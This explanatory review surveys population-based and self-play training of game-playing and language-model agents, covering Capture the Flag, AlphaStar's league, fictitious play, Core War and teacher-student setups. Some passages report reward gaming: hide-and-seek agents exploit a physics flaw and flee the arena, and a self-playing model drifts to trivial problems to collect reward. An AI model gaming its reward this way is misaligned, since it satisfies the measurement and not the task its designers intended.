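Forty people with experience of first-person games played in mixed tournaments with the agents, on maps that were new to both. The people did not know which players were agents and could not talk to each other. A pair of humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported ratings of 1,600 for the agents, 1,300 for strong human players and 1,050 for average ones. By the team formula, two agents would beat two strong players about 97% of the time. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the humans.

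Some of the agents' advantage came from faster reactions and more accurate tagging. They attempted a tag 258 milliseconds after an opponent came into view, compared with 559 for humans, and 80% of their tags succeeded, compared with 48% of humans' tags. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to human levels, the agents still won more often than humans did. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) describes a later experiment with agents trained to play while seeing everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%.

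Two professional games testers had more success playing as a team against two of the original agents on a single complicated map that had not appeared in training. After six hours, they could win consistently by studying the agents' preferred routes, drawing maps of them and agreeing how to capture flags while avoiding the agents. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice.

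The agents' networks were fixed during these matches, so they could not change their routes in response to earlier games. In training, they had always played on new maps against opponents from their own population, and being predictable to someone who studied one map for hours had never hurt their chances of being selected. Their skill carried over to new maps and teammates much better than it held up against a patient opponent.

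### What the network represented

The agents worked from pixels, and nobody told them the rules. To find out what the agents had learned about the game, Jaderberg and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a fact off a network's internal activity. The researchers asked 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had the flag, about five moments in the past, present and future. A probe for whether both flags had been dropped away from their bases scored 91% on the finished agent and 70% on the self-play agent trained with ordinary game points, where guessing would score 50%.

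Individual neurons represented some facts. One was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. After 45,000 games, this information was spread over many neurons, and by about 200,000 games it was concentrated in one. The agents learned first about their own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and teammates. On unfamiliar indoor maps, once they had found the entrances to both bases, they mostly recalled memories formed at those entrances.

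The agents kept track of things they could not currently see, which is good evidence that they had more than a fixed set of reflexes. It does not show what they were trying to achieve. Jaderberg and colleagues say the internal rewards let agents generate "their own internal goals", but an evolved reward may not be the trained agent's goal.

### Evolving the reward program itself

In Capture the Flag, selection could only change the sizes of 13 rewards that people had listed. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) lets selection change the entire reward function. Each member of the population is a pair, (Rᵢ, πᵢ), in which Rᵢ is a short program, written by a language model, that calculates a reward, and πᵢ is a policy trained on that reward. The agents have no match to win and never receive their environment's standard task reward.

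Without a match result, the system needs another way to decide which rewards to keep. It tests every policy on every reward and puts the results in a cross-fitness matrix:

F[i, j] = the average return of policy πᵢ under reward Rⱼ

Different programs may give rewards on very different scales, so for some purposes the system also rescales each column to run from 0 to 1. A made-up example with three card-arranging rewards shows how this works:

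| Policy trained on | Score for ascending order | Score for ascending order with equal gaps | Score for three of a kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ascending order with equal gaps | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three of a kind | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A pair survives if its policy is the best in the population at its own reward and beats a policy that acts at random. Here the first pair is eliminated, because the second policy is better at putting cards in ascending order than the policy trained to do it. The other two survive if they beat the random policy. The rule removes rewards that are too hard to learn from within the training budget and rewards at which another pair's policy already does better, but it doesn't test whether a reward is useful to anyone.

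The system then calculates specialist quality, which is the average of the diagonal (0.93 in the example), and behavioural diversity, which measures how different the rows are. Diversity is calculated by taking 1 minus the cosine of the angle between each pair of rows, then averaging over all pairs. In the example, the first two rows are similar, with a value of 0.14, and the third has nothing in common with either, giving a value of 1 for each of the other two pairs. The average is 0.71.

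A language model, the Planner, receives these figures, the matrix and the survivors. It decides how many new rewards to create, chooses up to three parents for each and writes an instruction, such as to combine two strategies. Its prompt tells it to explore more radically when quality is high and diversity is low, and to propose simpler changes when quality is low and diversity is high. A second model, the Mutator, turns each instruction into code. If the code fails a test run, the Mutator gets up to three more attempts. Each new reward is then used to train a new policy from scratch, while surviving policies stay frozen. Offspring therefore inherit ideas about what to reward but none of their parents' skills, unlike the copies in Capture the Flag.

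### Variety and transfer

Bolouri and colleagues ran Habitats in a small card-playing world and on three simulated bodies: a pole balanced on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged "cheetah". They compared it with two simpler methods. Direct Mutation has no Planner and alters each surviving reward in turn. Independent Generation writes new rewards without using any parents. The table gives the diversity of the final populations, averaged over three runs.

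| Environment | Habitats | Direct Mutation | Independent Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Cart and pole | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Hopper | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cheetah | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Habitats ranked first in every case, and its final specialist quality was slightly higher on average than Direct Mutation's (0.85 versus 0.82). The cheetah learned to crawl on its belly, jump on the spot and gallop backwards. In the card world, rewards became more complicated over time. A reward for ascending order led to one for ascending order with equal gaps, and then to one for consecutive numbers.

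In the card experiment, a policy trained on a reward called *The Composite Arithmetic Solver* outperformed four specialists on their own rewards, and all four died out. The population became less diverse until the Planner and Mutator produced new rewards based on prime numbers, divisibility and symmetrical patterns.

These diversity scores are not on a common scale, because each method's policies face only the rewards that the same method invented. In the Planner's prompt, a diversity below 0.3 counts as a sign of stagnation, and the hopper and cheetah populations ended below that even with Habitats. Their final populations contained on average only three and seven distinct behaviours, respectively, that clearly beat random action. Each environment also had only three runs, and the results for cards varied a lot between runs.

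A better test is whether the evolved policies help with other tasks. Bolouri and colleagues chose ten card tasks before evolution began. They took 15 surviving policies from each method, froze them and trained a controller to select which one acts at each step. They compared this controller with an ordinary policy trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 episodes, counting a tie as half a win.

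| Episodes of training for the controller | Habitats | Direct Mutation | Independent Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3% | 0% | 7% |
| 5,000 | 47% | 48% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 62% | 53% | 47% |
| 20,000 | 62% | 57% | 47% |

With Habitats policies, the controller did slightly better than training from scratch after half as many episodes. This comparison leaves out the work of evolving the policies, which is worthwhile only if people reuse them for many tasks. The margin is also smaller than it looks, because at 10,000 episodes the Habitats controller had a higher average score than the ordinary policy on only three of the ten tasks. It had a lower average on two, and both had the same perfect score on the other five.

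The ten tasks were also not very different from the evolved rewards. They included sorting cards in ascending order, collecting three of a kind and making a "sandwich" with matching outer cards. Habitats had produced close equivalents of all three without being given them. The experiment usefully shows that evolution can produce objectives similar to tasks that people might set in the same small world, but it doesn't test transfer to a different kind of problem.

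### What the designers still fixed

Habitats gives selection far more freedom than Capture the Flag did, but only over the reward. Designers chose the environments, bodies, actions, learning algorithm and policy architecture. They also wrote the survival rule, set the number of generations and told the Planner how to respond to low diversity. In longer, 30-generation runs, diversity in the card world settled near 0.6. Bolouri and colleagues say their bounded environments and time horizons rule out any claim of unbounded open-ended evolution.

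Much of the novelty also comes from the language model. When Bolouri and colleagues replaced only the model in the card world, switching from Gemini 3.5 Flash to the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, final diversity rose by 62%. A model trained on text about card games and animal gaits contains many human ideas about what is worth doing, and the prompts add more. The prompt for the cheetah environment lists running backward among its suggested objectives, although Bolouri and colleagues present the cheetah's backward gallop as their clearest example of a behaviour that emerged without a target.

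## Choosing opponents so that winning means improving

When agents compete, new opponents can supply challenges that designers would otherwise have to invent, but they also change what a score means. In *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, Reynolds evolved programs that steer simulated vehicles in a two-player game of tag. A program's fitness was the share of time it spent not being "it", averaged over 24 games against six random members of the population. One of the two players is always "it", so their scores add up to 100%. The population's average therefore stayed near 50% even as its programs progressed from wandering aimlessly to chasing and fleeing competently.

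Reynolds could also check progress against the ideal strategy, which in this simple game is to steer straight towards the other vehicle or directly away from it. Most games have no ideal player to compare with. Testing every program against every other also takes a lot of computation. In a population of 1,000, a full round robin takes 499,500 matches per generation, compared with 6,000 if each program plays six random opponents and 1,000 if each plays the previous champion once.

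### When beating the latest opponent is not progress

The simplest form of self-play trains an agent against its own latest version. This works well if the game is transitive, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe the ideal case by giving each agent a rating, f:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

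Here φ(v, w) can be v's chance of beating w, minus one half. An agent that improves against one opponent then improves against all of them. Self-play also keeps the opponent close to the agent's level. An agent that faces a much weaker opponent soon wins every game and has nothing left to learn from it.

Few games are purely transitive. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game of this two-player, win-or-lose kind splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which each agent's wins and losses cancel out. Suppose agents A, B and C have ratings of −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The cyclic part adds 0.3 to B's result against A, to C's against B and to A's against C. Their chances of winning are then:

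| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| B | 90% | – | 10% | 50% |
| C | 40% | 90% | – | 65% |

C is the best of the three on average, but A beats it 60% of the time. If training requires only that each new agent beats the current one, it can go from A to B to C and then back to A, replacing the best agent with the worst.

Rock-paper-scissors has no transitive part. If the first version of an agent always plays rock and each later version trains against the one before it, the second learns to play paper, the third learns scissors, and the fourth returns to rock. Each version beats its predecessor every time, but version 300 is as easy to beat as version 1.

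### Training against the average of the past

The classic remedy is fictitious play, in which each new move is the best response to the average of all the opponent's past moves. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact sequence for rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on. After 9k² steps, each player has played rock 3k² − 2k times, paper 3k² times and scissors 3k² + 2k times.

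| Steps | Rock | Paper | Scissors | What the best reply gains per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 (11%) | 3 (33%) | 5 (56%) | 0.22 |
| 36 | 8 (22%) | 12 (33%) | 16 (44%) | 0.11 |
| 900 | 280 (31%) | 300 (33%) | 320 (36%) | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 (33%) | 30,000 (33%) | 30,200 (34%) | 0.0022 |

The last column counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1. It approaches zero because playing each move a third of the time is the game's Nash equilibrium, a mixture that no opponent can beat on average. But the newest response never converges. After step 900, the next 61 responses are all rock, which always loses to paper. Researchers who kept only the latest agent would therefore have a player that is easy to beat, even though the whole collection is nearly unbeatable.

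Convergence is also slow. In 1959, the mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured that in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, fictitious play needs at most a hundred times as many steps to reduce the error tenfold. Wang disproved this with a game in which each player has ten moves to choose from and the same reduction takes roughly a thousand times as many steps. Outside zero-sum games, the average may never converge. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) reproduces a 1964 example in which the players, from a particular starting point, repeat each combination of moves for runs that grow exponentially longer.

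With neural networks, the usual approximation is to save copies of the agent during training and draw its opponents from them. Designers must choose which copies to store and how often to play each one, as Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) note in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*. They can sample all copies equally often or, as *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) describes, favor recent ones. They can also delete the oldest copies to save memory, but this is riskier in games with a large cyclic part because, according to *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), fictitious play with a fixed memory needs to store more strategies to converge in such games. Storing opponents does not guarantee that training will avoid cycling, since Hernandez and colleagues observed cycling under several self-play schemes in a simple test environment.

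### Choosing the mixture deliberately

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of opponents as a game in its own right, in which a "move" is to send out one of the stored agents. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), has five steps:

1. Start with one randomly acting policy for each player.
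2. Play the stored policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
3. Calculate from the table how often each stored policy should serve as an opponent.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn in those proportions.
5. Add the new policy to the store and return to step 2.

Several older methods differ only in step 3. Always choosing the newest policy gives the cycling form of self-play, and choosing all stored policies equally gives fictitious play. Choosing policies in the proportions given by the table's Nash equilibrium gives double oracle. In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle starting from rock adds paper, then scissors, and then finds the equilibrium of one third each. It needs only three policies, but these are all the possible strategies in this game.

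An equilibrium mixture may give no weight to some stored policies, so a new agent would get no practice against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every stored policy a minimum chance of selection. Filling in the table in step 2 requires each new policy to play all the old ones, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the method's main computational bottleneck. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) warns that the theoretical guarantees for equilibrium mixtures do not extend beyond two-player zero-sum games.

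Balduzzi and colleagues tested such mixtures on games in which players divide limited resources across several contests. Training against the equilibrium mixture did far better than self-play, but so did training against all stored agents equally. The best method encouraged agents to build on their strengths and ignore their weaknesses, which made the population more varied. This suggests that varied opponents matter more than calculating the exact equilibrium.

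### Prioritising difficult opponents

Drawing past opponents equally wastes many games on those that an agent already beats almost every time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, avoided this when they trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. In their method, prioritised fictitious self-play, a learning agent A meets the stored opponent B with probability

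P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over all the stored opponents C. The default weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the hardest opponents, more strongly the larger p is. An alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of similar strength. The example below uses p = 2 and three stored opponents.

| A's chance of beating the opponent | Equal sampling | Hardest first | Similar strength first |
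|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 50% | 33% | 24% | 65% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 23% |

Favouring hard opponents also changes what training rewards. Under equal sampling, an agent that beats 99 opponents and always loses to the hundredth wins 99% of its games, so training puts little pressure on it to change. When the hundredth opponent appears in nearly every game, the agent can only score well by learning to beat it. Matches between equals give a clearer learning signal, so AlphaStar used the second weighting for agents that were struggling.

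### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies, and they see only the parts of the map near their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. Players choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg), each with its own units. Many strategies have specific counter-strategies, so the cyclic part of the game is large.

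AlphaStar's league had twelve learning agents: three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters, divided equally among the races. Training regularly added frozen copies of these agents to a shared pool, which grew to almost 900 players over 44 days.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To become the final players | To find weaknesses in the current main agents | To find weaknesses in the whole league |
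| Opponents | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players, prioritised; 15% past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters, prioritised | Current main agents; if the chance of winning is below 20%, half the games are against past main agents of similar strength | All past players, prioritised |
| When a copy joins the store | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
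| Reset | Never | Every time a copy joins | With a 25% chance each time a copy joins |

If there are no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters, the main agents spend the 15% on self-play instead. A reset returns an exploiter to the network all the agents started from, which imitates human players. The exploiter can then look for a new weakness without first unlearning its last strategy. It does not have to be a good all-round player, because even an exploiter that can win only by a surprise early attack is useful if the main agents cannot yet defend against one.

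AlphaStar is less evolutionary than the populations in Capture the Flag. Its main agents never inherit each other's networks, and its exploiters add copies to the store after the time limit even if they have failed. The strongest players appear more often as opponents but don't have more descendants. AlphaStar is good evidence about how to choose opponents, but weak evidence about what selection among agents adds.

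### What the league contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the system in a smaller experiment that used one map, only Protoss players and 10 billion training steps. On their rating scale, a player that does nothing scores 0, the game's "very easy" built-in bot scores 418 and its "elite" bot scores 603. They first compared ways of choosing opponents in a league of only main agents.

| Opponents during training | Rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
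|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half prioritised past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Training against only the latest version produced a much higher rating than either method that used only past versions. With limited training time, learning quickly from an equal opponent apparently mattered more than avoiding cycles. But the agent trained this way lost to at least one of its own past versions more than half the time. Mixing in past opponents raised the lowest win rate against past versions from 46% to 71%. It added just 21 rating points, but the rating test may not have included the strategies the agent had forgotten.

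Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating further, from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The whole league's score for exploiting others without being exploitable itself rose from 6% to 35%, and then to 62%. The test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from the full system, so the version with both kinds of exploiter may have had a slight advantage from training against similar agents. Even so, the exploiters seem to have helped considerably.

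Nearly all the cycling involved exploiters. Among the Protoss players in the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted sets of three in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each in at least 70% of games. About 3 million of these sets included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so for them winning did mostly mean improving. The main agents also became better at beating 17 separately trained strategies from outside the league, such as early attacks with flying units.

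The final agents played anonymously on the game's online ranking system. They reached Grandmaster, its highest level, with all three races and were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches did not measure how well the agents would hold up against someone who played them repeatedly. Professional testers had beaten the Capture the Flag agents that way, and AlphaStar probably still had weaknesses too. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes exploiters that train towards specific goals and are much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters were.

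### How much came from human games

Before any reinforcement learning, AlphaStar's networks learned to predict human actions from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then from 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. The resulting agents already ranked above 84% of human players.

Human play continued to shape the agents afterwards. They received a penalty for choosing actions with very different probabilities from the imitating network. Main agents also sometimes received extra rewards for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order of its first 20 buildings and units. The smaller experiment shows the effect of each addition:

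| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was far worse than the "very easy" bot. Vinyals and colleagues explain why using the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries flying units, it will at first use them badly and lose more games. Random exploration is also very unlikely to produce the thousands of actions needed to build and use them well. No choice of opponents solves this, because even an opponent that punishes bad strategies cannot demonstrate a good one that neither player has found.

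AlphaStar started with a network that had already learned to play by imitation, which helps explain why it could learn mainly from match results when the Capture the Flag agent trained only on wins and losses learned nothing. League training then raised AlphaStar to Grandmaster level, but the experiment gives no sign that the same amount of training could have done so from scratch. A much longer run without human data might have done better.

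OpenAI Five, a team of agents that plays the five-a-side video game Dota 2, used a simpler mixture of opponents. According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), the agents played 80% of their games against their current version and 20% against past versions. How often each past version appeared depended on a score updated from game results. OpenAI Five defeated a professional team and 99.4% of its online opponents, although with restricted rules and hand-designed rewards. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that early in training, OpenAI Five pursued large group fights and could not recover if it fell behind. Later, it fought when it had a large advantage and avoided fights to gather resources when it was behind. Changing tactics with the state of the game in order to win is goal-directed behaviour, at least within Dota 2.

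### Evolving programs against all past champions

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) applied stored opponents to a system that does use selection. Its agents are short programs called warriors, which play the 1984 programming game Core War. The warriors share a simulated computer with 8,000 memory cells, and the last one running wins. A warrior can write an instruction into memory that stops any program that runs it. Because code and data share the same memory, warriors can also rewrite each other and themselves. Unlike the organisms in the digital worlds Tierra and Avida, warriors do not have to copy themselves to have descendants, because an external search program copies them.

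The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting merely to keep up with others that are also adapting. In round t, the system looks for the warrior that does best against all the earlier champions together:

wₜ = argmax E[Fitness(w; {w₀, …, wₜ₋₁})]

E is the average over random starting positions. In a battle of N warriors, the scoring program spreads N points evenly over the length of the battle and, at each moment, splits them equally among the warriors still running. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5.

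In each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini writes and alters the warriors. The search program keeps them in a grid, sorted by how much memory they use and how many parallel processes they start. It picks a random warrior from the grid, has the language model change it and tests the result. The new warrior takes its cell in the grid if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current occupant. Warriors therefore compete for a cell only with others that behave similarly, so an unusual one can survive long enough to have useful descendants. When Kumar and colleagues put all warriors in a single cell, performance fell, especially in later rounds.

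The experiment began with just one round against each of 294 human-written warriors, which produced 294 specialists. Of the human warriors, 283 (96.3%) lost to or tied with at least one specialist. But each specialist beat or tied with only 27.9% of them on average. The 96.3% is mostly evidence that the system can find a counter to almost any single opponent. A program can be very fit against one opponent without being good at Core War in general.

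Kumar and colleagues then ran many rounds from each of 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions on 317 human-written ones. Champions from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of these warriors, although they had not trained against them. One of the best defeated 80% and tied with another 4%. Using up to ten past champions as opponents in each round, instead of only the latest, also reduced the number of three-way rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%.

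The champions became more general even in runs that used only the latest champion as an opponent. However, every round also started its search with all past champions in the grid, so the search could build on a program that had an old skill even if the current opponent did not test it. These runs therefore do not show whether champions would still become more general if the system discarded older champions altogether.

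### More general but less varied

As the warriors became more general, champions from different runs became more alike in how they performed against each human warrior, but their source code did not. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve similar traits, such as eyes, in different ways. The convergence was weak and showed up only when they combined many runs. If the trend follows their fitted curve, the warriors would need exponentially many rounds to converge completely.

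These results count against the idea that competition automatically produces endless novelty. Balduzzi and colleagues call self-play open-ended because it keeps setting new objectives, but in Core War each new objective was to outlast a slightly different set of opponents under the same scoring rule. The outer objective never changed, and the champions' behaviour changed less and less over the rounds. The champions might still produce surprises for a long time, so the experiment doesn't rule out open-endedness as Hughes and colleagues define it. Lasting variety in the code doesn't establish open-endedness either, because different programs can behave in much the same way.

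Some of the slowdown comes from keeping past champions as opponents. The second champion makes up half of the next warrior's opponents, while the hundredth would make up only 1%. Keeping old opponents prevents cycling, but each new champion then changes the next one's task less. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve at once, so that the older opponents would keep changing too.

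## How competitors make each other's task harder

Reinforcement learning compares attempts that went well with attempts that went badly, so an agent learns nothing from a task it always completes or always fails. Suppose a language model tries a coding problem eight times, and training reinforces each attempt according to how far its reward exceeds the average of the eight. If the model has a 95% chance of success per attempt, all eight succeed 66% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the problem. If its chance is 50%, all eight have the same result less than 1% of the time.

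An opponent that improves along with the agent keeps the task near a useful middle level of difficulty without anyone measuring it. A task-setter, an agent that writes problems for another agent and gets more reward when they are hard, can do the same. Useful tasks stop appearing if the competitors run out of counter-strategies, or if the task-setter can get its reward without writing new problems.

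### Hide-and-seek

The best-known example of competitors making each other improve is OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. An autocurriculum is a series of tasks that competing agents create for each other.

One to three hiders and one to three seekers share a simulated arena with boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Both teams can move the boxes and ramps or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move during the first 96. At every later step, each hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Each seeker receives the opposite reward. Agents also lose 10 points for straying too far outside the arena. No reward depends on boxes or ramps.

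| Games played | Who adapted | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both teams | Seekers chase, and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and walls, and lock it |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Move a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the arena before building |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Use a locked ramp to get onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter |
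| Later | Hiders | Lock the spare boxes too |

The ramps were in the arena from the first game, but the seekers had little reason to learn to use them until the hiders had shelters. Baker and colleagues had expected the experiment to end when the hiders learned to lock the ramps away.

Seekers could ride on boxes because of a flaw in the simulation. Agents move by applying a force to themselves, even when they are not touching the ground, so a seeker that stood on a box and gripped it could move the box along with itself. Some hiders fled the arena while shielding themselves with boxes. Packt Hub, a technology news site, also reports that hiders used the physics to get rid of ramps and that seekers launched themselves into the air off walls. Competition favoured strategies that worked in the simulator, whether or not they would work in a real room.

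How far the agents progressed also depended on the arena and the scale of training. With random walls, all six stages appeared, even in one-on-one games with a fixed number of boxes. Without walls, four stages appeared when team sizes varied, but only two appeared in one-on-one games. According to OpenAI, runs that used too little experience per update never reached the fourth stage in the time allowed.

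Baker and colleagues think more training in the same arena would probably not produce a seventh strategy. The seekers had apparently run out of new ways to use the objects they had, although the hiders' defence was still imperfect. Teams of one or two hiders often did not have time to lock every box.

All the agents ran on copies of a single network, which improved by ordinary reinforcement learning. The experiment used no population-based training or evolved rewards, so it is evidence of what competition can do without selection.

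### Changing the arena as well

If a fixed arena eventually runs out of challenges, researchers can change it during training. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, did this with two-legged walkers on two-dimensional obstacle courses. POET creates new courses while it trains walkers to cross the existing ones, and it can vary both the kinds of obstacle and their difficulty. A walker that has learned one course can be the starting point for learning a harder one, so a designer does not need to arrange the courses in order. *Enhanced POET* (2020) describes the ideal result as an ever-expanding tree of challenges and solutions, but acknowledges that the original system still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation. POET could also create only obstacle courses, so every task was to walk across one.

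DeepMind's XLand varies the games too. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes it as a vast space of generated 3D worlds and multiplayer games. DeepMind trained successive populations of agents in it, each learning partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. This is selection, although the descendants inherit behaviour instead of weights. Researchers tracked the whole range of scores across many test tasks, so high scores on a few games could not hide failure on others. On games held back from training, the final agents showed some competence at almost every task, and the small percentage they failed completely were also impossible for humans.

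XLand is better evidence of general skill than hide-and-seek, because XLand's agents succeeded at games they had never played. But novelty can level off even with an enormous set of tasks, as it did for AdA.

### Four teachers and four students

Programming problems offer an even wider range of tasks, and a computer can check the answers by running the code. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained four teachers to write such problems and four students to solve them. All eight use the same frozen language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but each has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training can change.

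Each problem involves a short Python program, and the student has to work out a missing input, a missing output or the program itself. At every training step, the system pairs each teacher with a student of similar strength, using a version of AlphaStar's prioritised sampling. The teacher writes a batch of problems, and the student tries each valid one eight times. The rewards are:

- For each attempt, the student gets +1 if the answer is correct, −0.5 if it is wrong but in the right format, and −1 if the format is wrong.
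- For each problem, the teacher gets −1 if the program does not run or gives inconsistent results, 0 if all the student's attempts fail, and otherwise 1 − ρ, where ρ is the fraction of attempts that succeed.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the teacher's average reward for a valid problem is

1 − p − (1 − p)⁸

The last term is the probability that all eight attempts fail, which would otherwise earn the teacher a full point.

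| Student's chance of success per attempt | Teacher's average reward | Chance that all eight attempts have the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 66% |
| 26% | 0.65 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.8% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 66% |

The teacher's reward is highest for problems that the student solves about a quarter of the time. These problems are hard, but they usually give the student both successes and failures to learn from.

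Every ten steps, the system ranks the teachers and the students separately and replaces the weakest quarter of each group, one teacher and one student. Each replacement is either a mutated copy of a highly ranked adapter or a mixture of two. Some mutations add random noise to the weights, and one kind of mixture takes each layer from one parent or the other. In separate tests, the offspring needed 10 to 20 steps to perform as well as their parents, so some may face the next round of replacement before they catch up. Creus Castanyer and colleagues say that evolution only recombines and perturbs existing adapters, and that new behaviour still comes from gradient learning.

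### Why a single model settles on easy problems

For comparison, they trained a single adapter with an existing method, Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which the same model writes the problems and solves them. The adapter soon solved nearly everything it wrote, while its programs became shorter and simpler. By step 100, the most trivial of them only multiplied a number by three. In the population, the teachers' programs grew more complex, and the students' success rate kept rising and falling because teachers and students took turns outperforming each other.

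Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that a single model drifts towards problems it can reliably make valid and solve. The reward rule suggests why it stays there. Once the model solves every problem it writes, every valid problem earns 0, however elaborate it is, and every broken one earns −1. The reward then favours only writing fewer broken programs, and simple programs break least often. A harder problem would earn more, but the model first has to write one by chance, and it has practised only on the kind of program it tends to write. A separate student has its own weights and makes different mistakes, so the teacher is more likely to find a problem the student gets wrong.

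The table gives percentages of correct answers after training. Where a row has two numbers, the first is for teachers and the second for students.

| | LiveCodeBench (programming) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.3 | 55.0 | 6.7 | 38.8 |
| Single self-playing model | 16.5 | 65.5 | 8.3 | 42.3 |
| One teacher and one student | 16.6, 17.3 | 72.2, 73.8 | 0.0, 6.7 | 44.9, 45.4 |
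| Four teachers and four students | 27.1, 27.4 | 69.8, 70.0 | 5.8, 5.8 | 44.9, 45.5 |

The population of eight beat the single model by about three points on average, and even its weakest member scored higher than the single model, with 43.6. Creus Castanyer and colleagues write that the population won on every benchmark, but in their detailed results, which differ from the figures in their main text, the single model scored higher on AIME 2024 and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

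One teacher and one student did as well on average as four of each, so Creus Castanyer and colleagues call the separation of the two roles the primary driver of the improvement. The larger population did better on LiveCodeBench, scoring 27 against 17, but it also trained four times as many adapters. The experiments varied the number of adapters but not whether weak ones were replaced, so they cannot show how much selection contributed. A population of eight teachers and eight students averaged only about 42.5, but it had trained for half as long.

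### Plateaus and collapses

Separating the roles does not guarantee lasting progress. In R-Zero, an earlier system, a challenger writes maths questions for a solver, and the two are separate models. No program checks the answers, so R-Zero judges difficulty by how much the solver agrees with itself. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that give its most common answer, the challenger's reward is

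min(s, 1 − s)

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. If five of ten attempts agree, the reward before the penalty is 0.5, the maximum. If all ten agree, it is 0. The solver then trains to give the most common answer, whether or not it is correct.

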